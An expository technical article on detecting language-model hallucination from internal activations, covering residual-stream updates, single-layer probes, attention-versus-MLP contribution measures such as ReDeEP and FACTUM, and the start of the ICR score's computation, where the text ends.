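# Detecting hallucination from how a language model updates its residual stream across layers

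## The residual stream, hallucination and single-layer probes

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or that the document they are working from does not support. Some methods detect this by checking the text against an outside source, or by sampling several answers to see whether they agree. The detectors described here instead use the numbers a model computes while it processes or writes an answer to predict whether that answer is hallucinated.

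The simplest detectors of this kind use the numbers from a single layer of the model. Newer ones use how those numbers change from layer to layer. For example, *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector from the changes across all layers. Judging whether those changes add useful information requires knowing what a layer does, what "hallucinated" means in a given experiment, and how the single-layer detector works.

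### One token's path through a layer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 in a typical small model. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Each block computes an output of the same length as the vector and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running total the residual stream and described blocks as "reading" from it and "writing" to it.

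The value of the stream for one token after layer l is that token's hidden state, x_l. If a_l is the output of the attention block and m_l the output of the MLP block, then

x_l = x_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

In each layer, attention runs first, using the hidden states from the previous layer. The MLP block then takes x_(l-1) + a_l as its input, which is the stream after attention's output has been added. For example, suppose the stream has three numbers, (2, 0, 1), and attention adds (0.5, 1, 0). The MLP block receives (2.5, 1, 1). If it adds (-1, 0, 2), the new hidden state is (1.5, 1, 3), and the layer's update, the new hidden state minus the old one, is (-0.5, 1, 2). If attention had added something else, the MLP block would have had a different input and probably a different output, so it is hard to determine how much of an update is due to each block.

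Some models don't follow this order. GPT-J runs each layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel, so the MLP block doesn't receive that layer's attention output, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Standard "pre-norm" models rescale the vector before it enters each block. Most analyses omit this step from the equation, but the addition is still exact because the rescaling changes only the copy that the block receives.

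After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities for the next token. That final state is the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added. According to Elhage and colleagues, information written to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

### What the two blocks are thought to do

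Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several heads. For each token, a head computes weights for that token and all earlier ones, combines information from their streams using these weights, and writes the result to the current token's stream.

MLP blocks handle each token separately, and the usual account is that they retrieve stored associations. This account comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They split each MLP block into pairs of vectors. In each pair, the "key" responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the block adds the "value" to its output in proportion to that response. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern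 for every key. One key responded to text about television shows, another to sentences ending in a time range. In the upper layers, the values tended to favour tokens that plausibly came next.

The 2023 study by Geva and colleagues examined what both kinds of block do when a model recalls a fact, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (the answer is Apple). In GPT-2, early MLP blocks first added information related to the subject to the stream at the subject's last token. When the researchers zeroed the output of those blocks, the share of subject-related words they could decode from the stream fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention reduced it by less than 30%. Later, attention heads at the end of the prompt extracted the answer from the stream at the subject's last token.

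This fits the division of labour, but the same study found that in 30% of these extraction events in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, some attention head had the link from subject to answer encoded in its own weights. In those cases, attention was supplying the fact as well as moving it. These results are hard to reconcile with the stricter version that Zhang and colleagues start from, in which attention only redistributes what is already in the context and does not draw new knowledge from the model's parameters.

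Other experiments also suggest that factual recall tends to depend more on MLP blocks than on attention, though not always. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to memorise random pairs of items. A fully trainable model reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 19% with the MLP weights frozen at their random starting values and 69% with the weights that steer attention frozen. The MLP weights mattered more, but the model needed to train both to reach full accuracy. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) switched off blocks in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The MLP blocks were more strongly linked to factual tokens than the attention blocks were. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that, in principle,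 a transformer can select the fact with either an MLP or attention alone, and gives a construction for each.

The standard picture is therefore strictly true only about moving information between tokens, which requires attention. A stored fact can enter the residual stream from either the attention block or the MLP block.

### False, unsupported, or unsure

"Hallucination" covers several different failures, and a detector for one may be useless for another. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019. This is a faithfulness hallucination because the summary contradicts its source. A factuality hallucination contradicts facts about the world, whether or not there is a source to check.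 The vaccine summary is both, but some summaries have only one of these problems. A summary that adds a correct detail missing from the article is unsupported by its source but still true, and a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the article's error.

Early work on text generation mostly used "hallucination" to mean output unsupported by a source. The emphasis moved towards factual error as chatbots began answering questions without a source. A false answer does not always mean that the model lacks the fact. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) collected 4,004 questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly when asked directly. When they rewrote each question to assume a falsehood, such as Einstein winning his Nobel Prize in 1920 (the correct year is 1921), accuracy dropped to 24.3%.

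A model is uncertain when it spreads its probability over several competing answers. Uncertain answers are often wrong, but a model can also be wrong with high certainty or right with low certainty. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) took questions that three models answered reliably when prompted plainly, then reworded the prompts, keeping their meaning, until the models got some of them wrong. The models made between 9% and 43% of these errors with high certainty, depending on the model and setting. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) plots correct answers at widely varying levels of certainty.

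Papers also use the word "confident" in different senses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an answer whose wording expresses no doubt, while Simhi and colleagues measure the model's probabilities. An answer can be worded with certainty even when the model's probability is spread over many alternatives.

Most of the field has not separated hallucination from uncertainty. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Only 23% treated detecting it as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should make the distinction, and four said that their own paper had. The distinction matters because a detector trained on examples learns the distinction in its labels. If most wrong answers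 in the training data are also hesitant, a detector of hesitation will appear to detect falsehood.

### Building a single-layer probe

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations while the model itself stays fixed. A single-layer probe sees the hidden state of one layer and nothing else. Building one goes like this:

1. Choose a layer and a token. The last token of the statement or answer is a common choice, since its hidden state can draw on all the text before it. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, used the last token of the prompt instead, to test whether an error is predictable before the model has written any of its answer.
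2. Collect answers and label them. For the trivia questions in the same study, the researchers compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, then passed the unmatched answers to a second language model acting as judge. They dropped refusals and answers the judge could not label. For one model, 10,000 test questions yielded 6,827 correct answers, 2,778 hallucinated ones and 395 discards.
3. Fit the classifier. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1.
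4. Score new answers. Run the model, take the hidden state from the same layer and position, and apply the classifier. This step needs no reference answer.

The standard historical example is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), which Azaria and Mitchell (2023) presented in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, most of them from reference tables. For example, they made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by swapping in the number from another row. They fed the statements to two models, OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state at the final word. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning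 what true sentences about one topic look like.

The models processed these statements as teacher-forced text rather than writing them. For a harder test, Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B write 245 sentences making factual claims, which three people fact-checked. About half were true. The researchers tried five layers throughout.

| Layer (of 32) | Llama 2, prewritten: accuracy | OPT, prewritten: accuracy | OPT, own sentences: accuracy | OPT, own sentences: AUROC |
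|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83% | 65% | 56% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 81% | 71% | 60% | 0.72 |
| 24 | 76% | 69% | 61% | 0.74 |
| 28 | 73% | 65% | 64% | 0.76 |
| 32 | 71% | 64% | 62% | 0.76 |

Guessing would give 50%, and OPT scored about 54% on the prewritten statements when asked directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The hidden states clearly held information that the model's own answers did not reveal. But the drop on sentences OPT wrote itself is large, and its severity seems to differ between the last two columns.

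### Reading an AUROC

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual yardstick for hallucination detectors. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one. Suppose a detector gives five answers these scores, where higher means more suspect:

| Answer | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | hallucinated |
| B | 0.81 | correct |
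| C | 0.67 | hallucinated |
| D | 0.40 | correct |
| E | 0.15 | correct |

Pairing each hallucinated answer (A and C) with each correct one (B, D and E) gives six pairs. The detector ranks A above B, D and E, and ranks C above D and E but below B. It gets five of the six pairs right, so its AUROC is 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off. If we halve every score, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but a user who flags everything above 0.5 will flag nothing and miss both hallucinations.

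With a cut-off of 0.5, SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences OPT generated as true. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, which was about 0.88 for layer 28, and accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 71%. A good AUROC means that a useful cut-off may exist, but finding it requires labelled answers from the setting where the detector will run.

### One stop or the whole route

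SAPLMA was trained only on affirmative statements. According to *Truth is Universal* (2024), later critics concluded that its classifier had learned a feature that tracked truth only within its training data. The same concern applies to any trained probe, whatever its input.

Choosing a layer is a problem specific to single-layer probes. In the table, the best layer is 16 for Llama 2 and 20 for OPT, but 28 for OPT when it generates the sentences itself. Azaria and Mitchell said they had no good guess why the best layer changed. Current practice is to try many layers and keep the best one. *LUMOS* (2026), which uses SAPLMA for comparison, for example, picks the layer with the highest AUROC on held-out data. This works, but it requires extra labels, and the best layer may change with the task.

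Azaria and Mitchell suggested combining several layers as future work. Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that any single hidden state is static and local, so a probe on it misses how the stream evolved. The equation gives this some support, because a hidden state is a running total and different sequences of additions can reach the same total. But the hidden states of all tokens at one layer determine everything the later layers compute from them, so a feature drawn from those later layers cannot add information that was absent at that layer. It may still put the information in a form that a small classifier can use, or bring in information from tokens that a one-token probe ignores.

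Experiments are needed to determine which consideration matters more in practice. They should test whether the updates across layers help detect hallucinated answers beyond what a probe can detect from a single well-chosen layer.

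## Measuring what attention and MLP blocks write

To run such an experiment, a researcher must turn each update into numbers that a small classifier can use. Each update is the sum of an attention output and an MLP output, so the most direct approach is to measure the two separately. Much of this work tests the idea that a model hallucinates when its MLP blocks contribute too much stored knowledge and its attention heads contribute too little from the source document. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure "contribution" in different ways.

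### Five measures

**Length.** The length, or norm, of the MLP output m_l is ‖m_l‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The same formula gives ‖a_l‖, the length of the attention output a_l.

An output of length 2 changes a short stream proportionally more than a long one. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) therefore divides the length of each block's output by the length of the stream the block receives. This relative length is ‖a_l‖ / ‖x_(l-1)‖ for attention and ‖m_l‖ / ‖x_(l-1) + a_l‖ for the MLP block.

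**Cosine.** The cosine of two vectors, u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and -1 if they are opposite. A researcher can compare the two blocks' outputs with each other, or compare one output with the stream. When comparing an output with the stream, Csordás and colleagues take a positive cosine to mean that the block strengthens features already there, a negative cosine to mean that it erases them, and a cosine near zero to mean that it adds something new. They warn that this is only a rough guide. For example, if a block erases one feature and adds another, the cosine won't show the new feature.

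**Projection.** Choose a direction d of length 1, such as the average hidden state for hallucinated answers minus the average for correct ones, rescaled. The projections d·a_l and d·m_l are how far each block moves the stream along that direction. Projections add up exactly:

d·x_L = d·x_0 + the sum over all layers of (d·a_l + d·m_l)

Here x_0 is the original token vector and x_L is the final hidden state. Because the blocks' contributions add up, we can calculate how much of the final separation between two groups of answers came from each block. Lengths and cosines don't add up this way.

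**Change in the logit lens.** The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to an earlier hidden state, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there:

q(x) = softmax(LayerNorm(x) W_U)

The matrix W_U produces the token scores, and softmax turns them into probabilities. Applying the lens just before and just after an MLP block gives two distributions. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if they are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most 0.69. If the lens gives Paris and Rome 50% each before the block, then 90% and 10% after it, the divergence is about 0.10. It would be the same if Rome had risen to 90% instead, so the divergence measures how much the prediction moved, not whether it moved towards the truth.

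In an example of the first four measures, the stream entering a layer is (4, 3), attention adds (3, 0), the MLP block adds (-2, 0), and the chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Measure | Attention | MLP block | Whole update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Length relative to the stream it joins | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Cosine with that stream | 0.80 | -0.92 | 0.80 |
| Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | -1.2 | 0.6 |

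The cosine between the two outputs is -1. Their lengths add up to 5, but the total update is (1, 0), which has a length of 1. Comparing hidden states only at the ends of layers therefore misses most of what the blocks write.

Attention and MLP blocks in real models can also have opposite effects. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports measurements from two models on three datasets at a compression bottleneck in the network. Attention raised the effective rank of the representation, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, by about 5% on average, while the MLP block lowered it by about 7%. The signs were opposite in all six combinations of model and dataset. The net change in effective rank across a layer can therefore be much smaller than either block's effect, though this doesn't prove that the blocks' output vectors point in opposite directions.

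Some methods measure the blocks together. The ICR score of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, compares a layer's whole update with its attention pattern.

### What can go wrong

Raw update lengths are hard to compare across layers because the stream grows. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple model of this growth. If every update has length 1 and the updates are independent, the stream's length after L updates is about √L. The next update is then about a quarter of the stream's length after 16 updates and about an eighth after 64.

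The stream's length affects how far an update can turn it. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns a stream of length 2 by about 27 degrees, but a stream of length 20 by only about 3 degrees. Later blocks receive a rescaled copy of the stream, so an update affects them mostly by changing the stream's direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that a layer can therefore make a large update that has little effect.

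Real models don't follow the √L rule exactly. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that relative contributions were fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) also describes much larger relative updates in the first few and final layers than in between. Growth matters less if a detector compares correct and hallucinated answers at the same layer, but a few layers can dominate an average or slope taken across the whole network.

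A standard pre-norm model adds each block's output directly to the stream. Some architectures rescale the output first, a design that *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists among the ways to limit the stream's growth. Gemma 2, for example, has four normalisation steps per layer, including one after each block. Recording the MLP block's output before the normalisation that follows it gives a vector that the model never adds to the stream.

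The safest method is to record the residual stream itself before attention, between the two blocks, and after the MLP block. Subtracting the first recording from the second gives attention's contribution, and subtracting the second from the third gives the MLP block's. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure for Gemma 2. Yet it reports that late MLP blocks each add 5 to 7 units to the separation it measures, and elsewhere that the separation at any single MLP output is about 0.01. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they come from different recording points.

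Even when recorded correctly, the two contributions aren't independent, because a large MLP output may be a response to information attention just added. If attention copies the right sentence from a document and the MLP block then strengthens the right answer, a length-based score will count the MLP block's output as "stored knowledge".

The logit lens can also give misleading predictions, because it applies the model's final conversion step to earlier hidden states, and the model learned that step for final ones. Csordás and colleagues found that these predictions began to approach the model's actual output around the middle of the network, at about the depth where relative contributions dropped. A late MLP block's update can therefore be short relative to the stream and still shift the predicted words considerably.

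The final prediction can be split among the blocks more directly. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) shows that the token scores are a sum with one term per block once the scale of the final normalisation is fixed, although that scale depends on the whole stream. *TPA* (2025) divides each token's probability among seven sources, including the user's question, the retrieved documents, the MLP blocks and the final normalisation itself.

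### ReDeEP

The best-known test of the "too much MLP, too little attention" idea uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) studied responses that contradicted or went beyond accurate, relevant documents, and counted them as hallucinations.

They gave each response two kinds of score. The external context score is meant to capture how much the model used the documents. For each attention head and each generated token, they:

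1. took the 10% of document tokens to which the head gave the most attention;
2. averaged those tokens' hidden states from the last layer;
3. calculated the cosine between that average and the generated token's own last-layer hidden state.

This score is high if the generated token ends up resembling the passages the head attended to, whichever block caused the resemblance. It doesn't use the attention output a_l, so it doesn't directly measure what attention writes.

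The parametric knowledge score is meant to capture how much the model used its stored knowledge. It is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the logit-lens distributions before and after an MLP block. Sun and colleagues averaged both scores over the tokens of the response.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful responses than on hallucinated ones. In the later layers, the MLP scores were higher on hallucinated responses. Both results fit the idea, but a follow-up by the same researchers complicates the part about attention. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the document passage that received the most attention during hallucinated responses was the relevant one. It was in 77.5% of cases, so the model had usually attended to the right passage but failed to use it.

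Sun and colleagues also intervened on the model, replacing the attention scores of 32 heads with noise and, separately, multiplying the output of five late MLP blocks by ten. Both changes made truthful responses less probable, and by more than the same changes to nearby heads or blocks did. This shows that truthful responses depend on these components working normally, but I would not infer much about hallucination from it, because multiplying a block's output by ten is far outside anything the model does by itself.

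ReDeEP, the detector, combines the two scores for each token t:

H(t) = α × (sum of MLP scores over selected layers) - β × (sum of context scores over selected heads)

Both coefficients are positive, so a high MLP score counts towards hallucination and a high context score against it. The researchers chose the layers, heads and coefficients using labelled data. A second version divides the documents and response into chunks and uses a separate text-embedding model to compare them. The table gives AUROC for the token version on RAGTruth, a human-annotated set of answers, summaries and descriptions of structured data. SAPLMA is the hidden-state probe described earlier.

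| Model | SAPLMA | MLP score alone | Context score alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

Most of the detection performance comes from the context score. Adding the MLP score raises AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, though it adds 0.04 to 0.10 in the chunk version. ReDeEP beats SAPLMA by a modest 0.015 to 0.043 in the table. The choice of layers also fits poorly with the theory that a few late MLP blocks cause hallucination, since the token version's best setting for Llama-3-8B used 30 of the model's 32 MLP blocks.

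Sun and colleagues then tried to reduce hallucination by strengthening the selected heads and weakening the selected MLP blocks whenever a token's score was too high. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat more truthful. Because the method made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which change helped.

*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly supports ReDeEP. It recalculated ReDeEP's scores for a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, answering questions about company financial reports. Hallucinated responses again had higher MLP scores in the later layers and lower context scores. But ReDeEP had found that the most informative attention heads tended to be "copying heads", which reproduce earlier tokens, and *InterpDetect* found no such link.

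ReDeEP's performance varies a lot between datasets. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) tested it on three sets of questions that models answered from a database of linked facts, and AUROC ranged from 0.53, barely above chance, to 0.80. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) applied it to responses written by other models and concluded that the MLP score from a 13-billion-parameter Llama was probably less informative there. The DarkLens detector in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) still uses ReDeEP's MLP score, but subtracts a new measure of how much the model relied on the context.

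### FACTUM

In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about MLP blocks. They studied citations in long reports that Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote from up to 15 documents, marking each sentence with the number of its source. A citation counted as hallucinated if the cited document did not support the sentence, even if the sentence was true.

The researchers took four kinds of measurement at the citation number:

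- **Contextual alignment** is the cosine between the citation token's last-layer hidden state and an average of the document tokens' last-layer hidden states, weighted by attention. It resembles ReDeEP's context score but covers all the document tokens and leaves out the rest of the prompt.
- **Attention sink use** is the share of a head's attention that goes to the very first token. Models often direct spare attention there, and Dassen and colleagues suggest that this helps them combine information over long texts.
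- **Parametric force** is ‖m_l‖, the length of the MLP output.
- **Pathway alignment** is the cosine between a_l and m_l.

Correct citations had higher parametric force than hallucinated ones in both models. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model is using its stored knowledge to confirm the content of the documents. Pathway alignment was also higher for correct citations in the 3B model. In the 8B model, it was higher with two of the three classifiers they tried but lower with logistic regression, which gave the best AUROC.

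That inconsistency probably comes from how Dassen and colleagues processed the scores. A model has hundreds of heads and dozens of layers, so each score produces many numbers per citation. They reduced these to a single feature per score, chosen because it predicted the labels better than the other candidates, which included slopes across layers and terms from a Fourier transform. "Higher parametric force" could therefore mean, for example, that the length of the MLP outputs rose more steeply with depth, rather than that the outputs were longer on average.

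The datasets are also small. The 3B model produced 301 citations, 93 of them hallucinated, and the 8B model produced 572, with 107 hallucinated. A language model labeled the citations, and its agreement with human assessors on a sample of 100 was substantial but imperfect (kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). With so few hallucinated citations, each AUROC below has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

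| Detector | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| ReDeEP's two scores, logistic regression | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| ReDeEP's two scores, boosting machine | 0.610 | 0.613 |
| FACTUM, logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.737 |
| FACTUM, boosting machine | 0.700 | 0.736 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the model and needs no trained classifier. FACTUM scores 0.07 to 0.08 higher than perplexity. FACTUM's headline improvement of up to 37.5% over earlier methods comes from comparing its 0.737 with 0.536, ReDeEP's worst result in the table. Against ReDeEP's better classifier on the same model, the improvement is 20%. With logistic regression on the 8B model, only a third of the citations FACTUM flagged were hallucinated.

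FACTUM is evidence that strong MLP updates don't always signal hallucination. It is weaker evidence that they signal correctness in general.

### Are attention features more informative?

Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, fed the source, question and finished answer to a second, small model and measured its activations rather than those of the model that wrote the answer. This works for text from any model, including closed ones such as GPT-4. But the activations come from teacher-forced text, so they reflect how the second model processes the answer, not how the first model wrote it.

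The researchers tested seven reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and trained classifiers on up to 18 kinds of signal. On RAGTruth, the best AUROC for each reading model was between 0.81 and 0.84, and model size made little difference. They compare these figures with ReDeEP's 0.73 for Llama-2-7B. The gain would look smaller if they compared them with ReDeEP's 0.82 for Llama-2-13B. One of the 18 signals was the output of a separate, ready-made hallucination detector, so the result doesn't come from internal measurements alone.

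Two attention signals, how much each head attended to the source and how widely it spread that attention, accounted for over 88% of the feature importance in a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. This doesn't show that attention features are more informative than the others, because they also make up about 85% to 96% of the features across the seven models. If every feature were equally useful, attention's share of the importance would fall in that same range. Attention has so many features because the researchers recorded both attention signals for every head in every layer, but the MLP signal only once per layer. For Llama-3-8B, that makes 2,048 attention features out of 2,135.

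Singh and colleagues measured the MLP signal as the length of the MLP output in each layer. Its relationship with hallucination reversed when they tested the same models on another benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, instead of their own test data. They had cut source documents to 1,200 characters for training, while those in the new benchmark averaged around 3,000. They believe the longer sources made the reading models rely more on the text and less on memory.

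### Are MLP outputs more informative?

Galeone and colleagues compared attention and MLP blocks by projection, mainly in Gemma 2-2B. They asked the model about invented things ("What is the capital of Norlandia?") and real ones, 50 of each. They labelled each question by whether the thing existed, so the experiment tested whether the model could recognise a question likely to cause hallucination, not whether a particular answer was hallucinated.

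The researchers computed the direction from the output matrix W_U by averaging its vectors for cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracting the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". At the end of the prompt, invented names were 49.8 units further along this direction than real ones. MLP blocks contributed 42.3 units of this difference and attention contributed 7.5, a ratio the researchers give as 5.66. Most of the MLP contribution came from layers 18 to 25 of the 26-layer model.

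The ratio is accurate for this direction, but it doesn't show that MLP blocks are where the model recognises an invented name. A linear probe separated the two groups perfectly at layer 5, long before the layers that contributed most. Even the length of the name's vector before any layer had run gave 83% accuracy. The late MLP blocks seem to use this earlier distinction to move the stream towards cautious words.

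The choice of direction also matters. Galeone and colleagues built a second direction by taking the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. It also separated the groups perfectly, but its cosine with the first direction was 0.11, so the two directions are nearly perpendicular. Measuring how much attention and MLP blocks write along the second direction could give a quite different ratio.

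The researchers next removed attention's output from some layers, which also changes what the MLP blocks receive. Removing it from layer 17 onwards raised the share of invented questions that the model refused to answer from 60% to 75%, while accuracy on real questions fell from 100% to 95%. These percentages fit a set of 20 questions of each kind, which would mean three more refusals and one more wrong answer. Removing attention from layer 13 onwards left the model unable to answer anything correctly. Late attention may be unnecessary for these short questions, but the experiment gives little evidence about tasks where the model has to consult a document throughout its answer.

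They also tried to reduce hallucination by steering, which means adding a direction to the residual stream while the model generates its answer. Adding the cautious-word direction cut the share of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Adding the direction built from average hidden states made the model refuse less often, even though that direction detected invented names perfectly.

A third direction, built from words that begin refusals, had a cosine of only 0.12 with the cautious-word direction. Galeone and colleagues rotated the cautious-word direction 15 degrees towards it and tested the rotated direction on new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible-sounding ones. The steered model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. So a signal can be excellent for detection and still have little effect, or even the wrong effect,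 on what the model says.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues also studied MLP blocks, but at the level of individual neurons, each of which corresponds to one of the key-value pairs described earlier. They ranked neurons by how much a quantity based on their activation differed between hallucinated and truthful answers, weighted by the length of the neuron's value vector. They selected neurons using one dataset of factual prompts, then trained classifiers on those neurons for two other datasets.

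With several thousand neurons from across the layers, a small neural network reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.84 on trivia questions. The same kind of classifier reached 0.82 to 0.84 on the last layer's hidden state. When the hidden-state probe used its best layer and the neurons came only from that layer and earlier ones, the neuron classifier's AUROC was only 0.002 to 0.010 higher, even though it drew on many layers.

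At that scale, it hardly mattered which neurons were used. On the dataset used to select them, random sets of the same size did slightly better than the selected ones. Information about hallucination therefore seems to be spread widely through the MLP blocks. Selection helped mainly with very small sets. On trivia questions, a linear classifier using 16 selected neurons outperformed one using the entire last hidden state. Derogar Odolou and colleagues did no causal tests and did not run the same comparison on attention outputs, so their results don't show whether attention or MLP blocks are more informative.

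### Task, model or measure?

ReDeEP and FACTUM conflict most directly. In one, high MLP scores accompany hallucination, and in the other they accompany correct citations.

The choice of model probably does not explain the difference between the two results. ReDeEP found that a higher value of its MLP score indicated hallucination in Llama-3-8B, while FACTUM found that a higher value of its MLP score indicated correctness in Llama-3.1-8B, a closely related model of the same size. Tan and colleagues also found ReDeEP's pattern in a Qwen model.

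The tasks differ more. ReDeEP detects unsupported content anywhere in a response. A date recalled from memory instead of taken from the document is the kind of error that MLP blocks might cause. FACTUM checks a single citation number. The model has no stored knowledge of which document is number 3 in the prompt, so a strong MLP update at that token can hardly be the recall of a wrong fact. It may reflect the model settling on a number that attention has already identified. Singh and colleagues saw a reversal with the measure and models unchanged, which also suggests that the data alone can flip the sign.

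The measures also differ, since ReDeEP uses the change in predicted words, while FACTUM uses the length of the MLP output or a trend in that length. Dassen and colleagues tested ReDeEP's two scores on their own citations, which keeps the task and model fixed. With logistic regression, replacing those scores with contextual alignment and parametric force raised AUROC from 0.536 to 0.677 on the 8B model, but only from 0.668 to 0.676 on the 3B model. This also replaced the attention measure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the MLP measure.

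My best guess is that the task explains most of the disagreement and the measure explains some of it. A fairly simple experiment could check this by labelling both the factual claims and the citations in one model's RAG reports, then calculating the logit-lens change and the MLP output length for each. The task is responsible if both measures are high for false claims and low for false citations, whereas the choice of measure is responsible if the two disagree on the same tokens. Until someone does this, a detector that treats strong MLP updates as a warning sign needs checking on labelled examples of the task where it will run.

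## How the ICR score compares an update with attention

The ICR score (Information Contribution to Residual Stream) of Zhang and colleagues uses only a layer's total update and its attention pattern, so a detector doesn't have to measure the attention and MLP blocks separately. If the update points towards the tokens the layer attended to, the score is low, and they conclude that attention drove the update. If it points elsewhere, the score is high, and they conclude that the MLP block did. The score helps detect hallucinations, but there is little evidence that it identifies which block drove the update.

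### Why not use a simple ratio?

Zhang and colleagues reject attention's share of the update, a_l / (a_l + m_l), as a measure because m_l depends on a_l. The ratio doesn't distinguish between an MLP block that added new knowledge and one that only strengthened what attention had just added.

A more basic problem is that vectors can't be divided, so the ratio has to use their lengths or some other number. With lengths, attention's "share" can exceed 1 when the blocks' outputs partly cancel. In the earlier example with outputs of (3, 0) and (-2, 0), it would be 3.

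The ICR score avoids the first problem by counting the MLP block's reinforcement as part of attention's contribution. If the MLP block only strengthens what attention wrote, the update keeps roughly the same direction and the score stays low. A low score is therefore supposed to mean that attention set the direction of the update, even if the MLP block added much of its length.

The score needs only hidden states and attention scores, so a researcher doesn't have to work out where to record each block's output in models such as Gemma 2.

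### Computing the score

For one token at one layer, the calculation goes like this:

1. **Average the attention logits.** Each attention head gives every context token a raw score, or logit, before turning the scores into weights. Average these logits over all the heads, then apply softmax. The result is one attention distribution, which sums to 1.
2. **Take the update.** Call the layer's update for this token u.
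3. **Project the update onto each context token.** For context token j, with hidden state x_j after the layer, calculate p_j = u·x_j / ‖x_j‖. This is how far the update moves in the direction of that token's hidden state.
4. **Apply softmax to the projections.** This gives a second distribution over the same tokens.
5. **Keep the 20 tokens with the most attention.**
6. **Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence** between the two distributions on those tokens.

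For two distributions P and Q, let M be their average, (P + Q) / 2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × sum of P_j log(P_j / M_j) + ½ × sum of Q_j log(Q_j / M_j)

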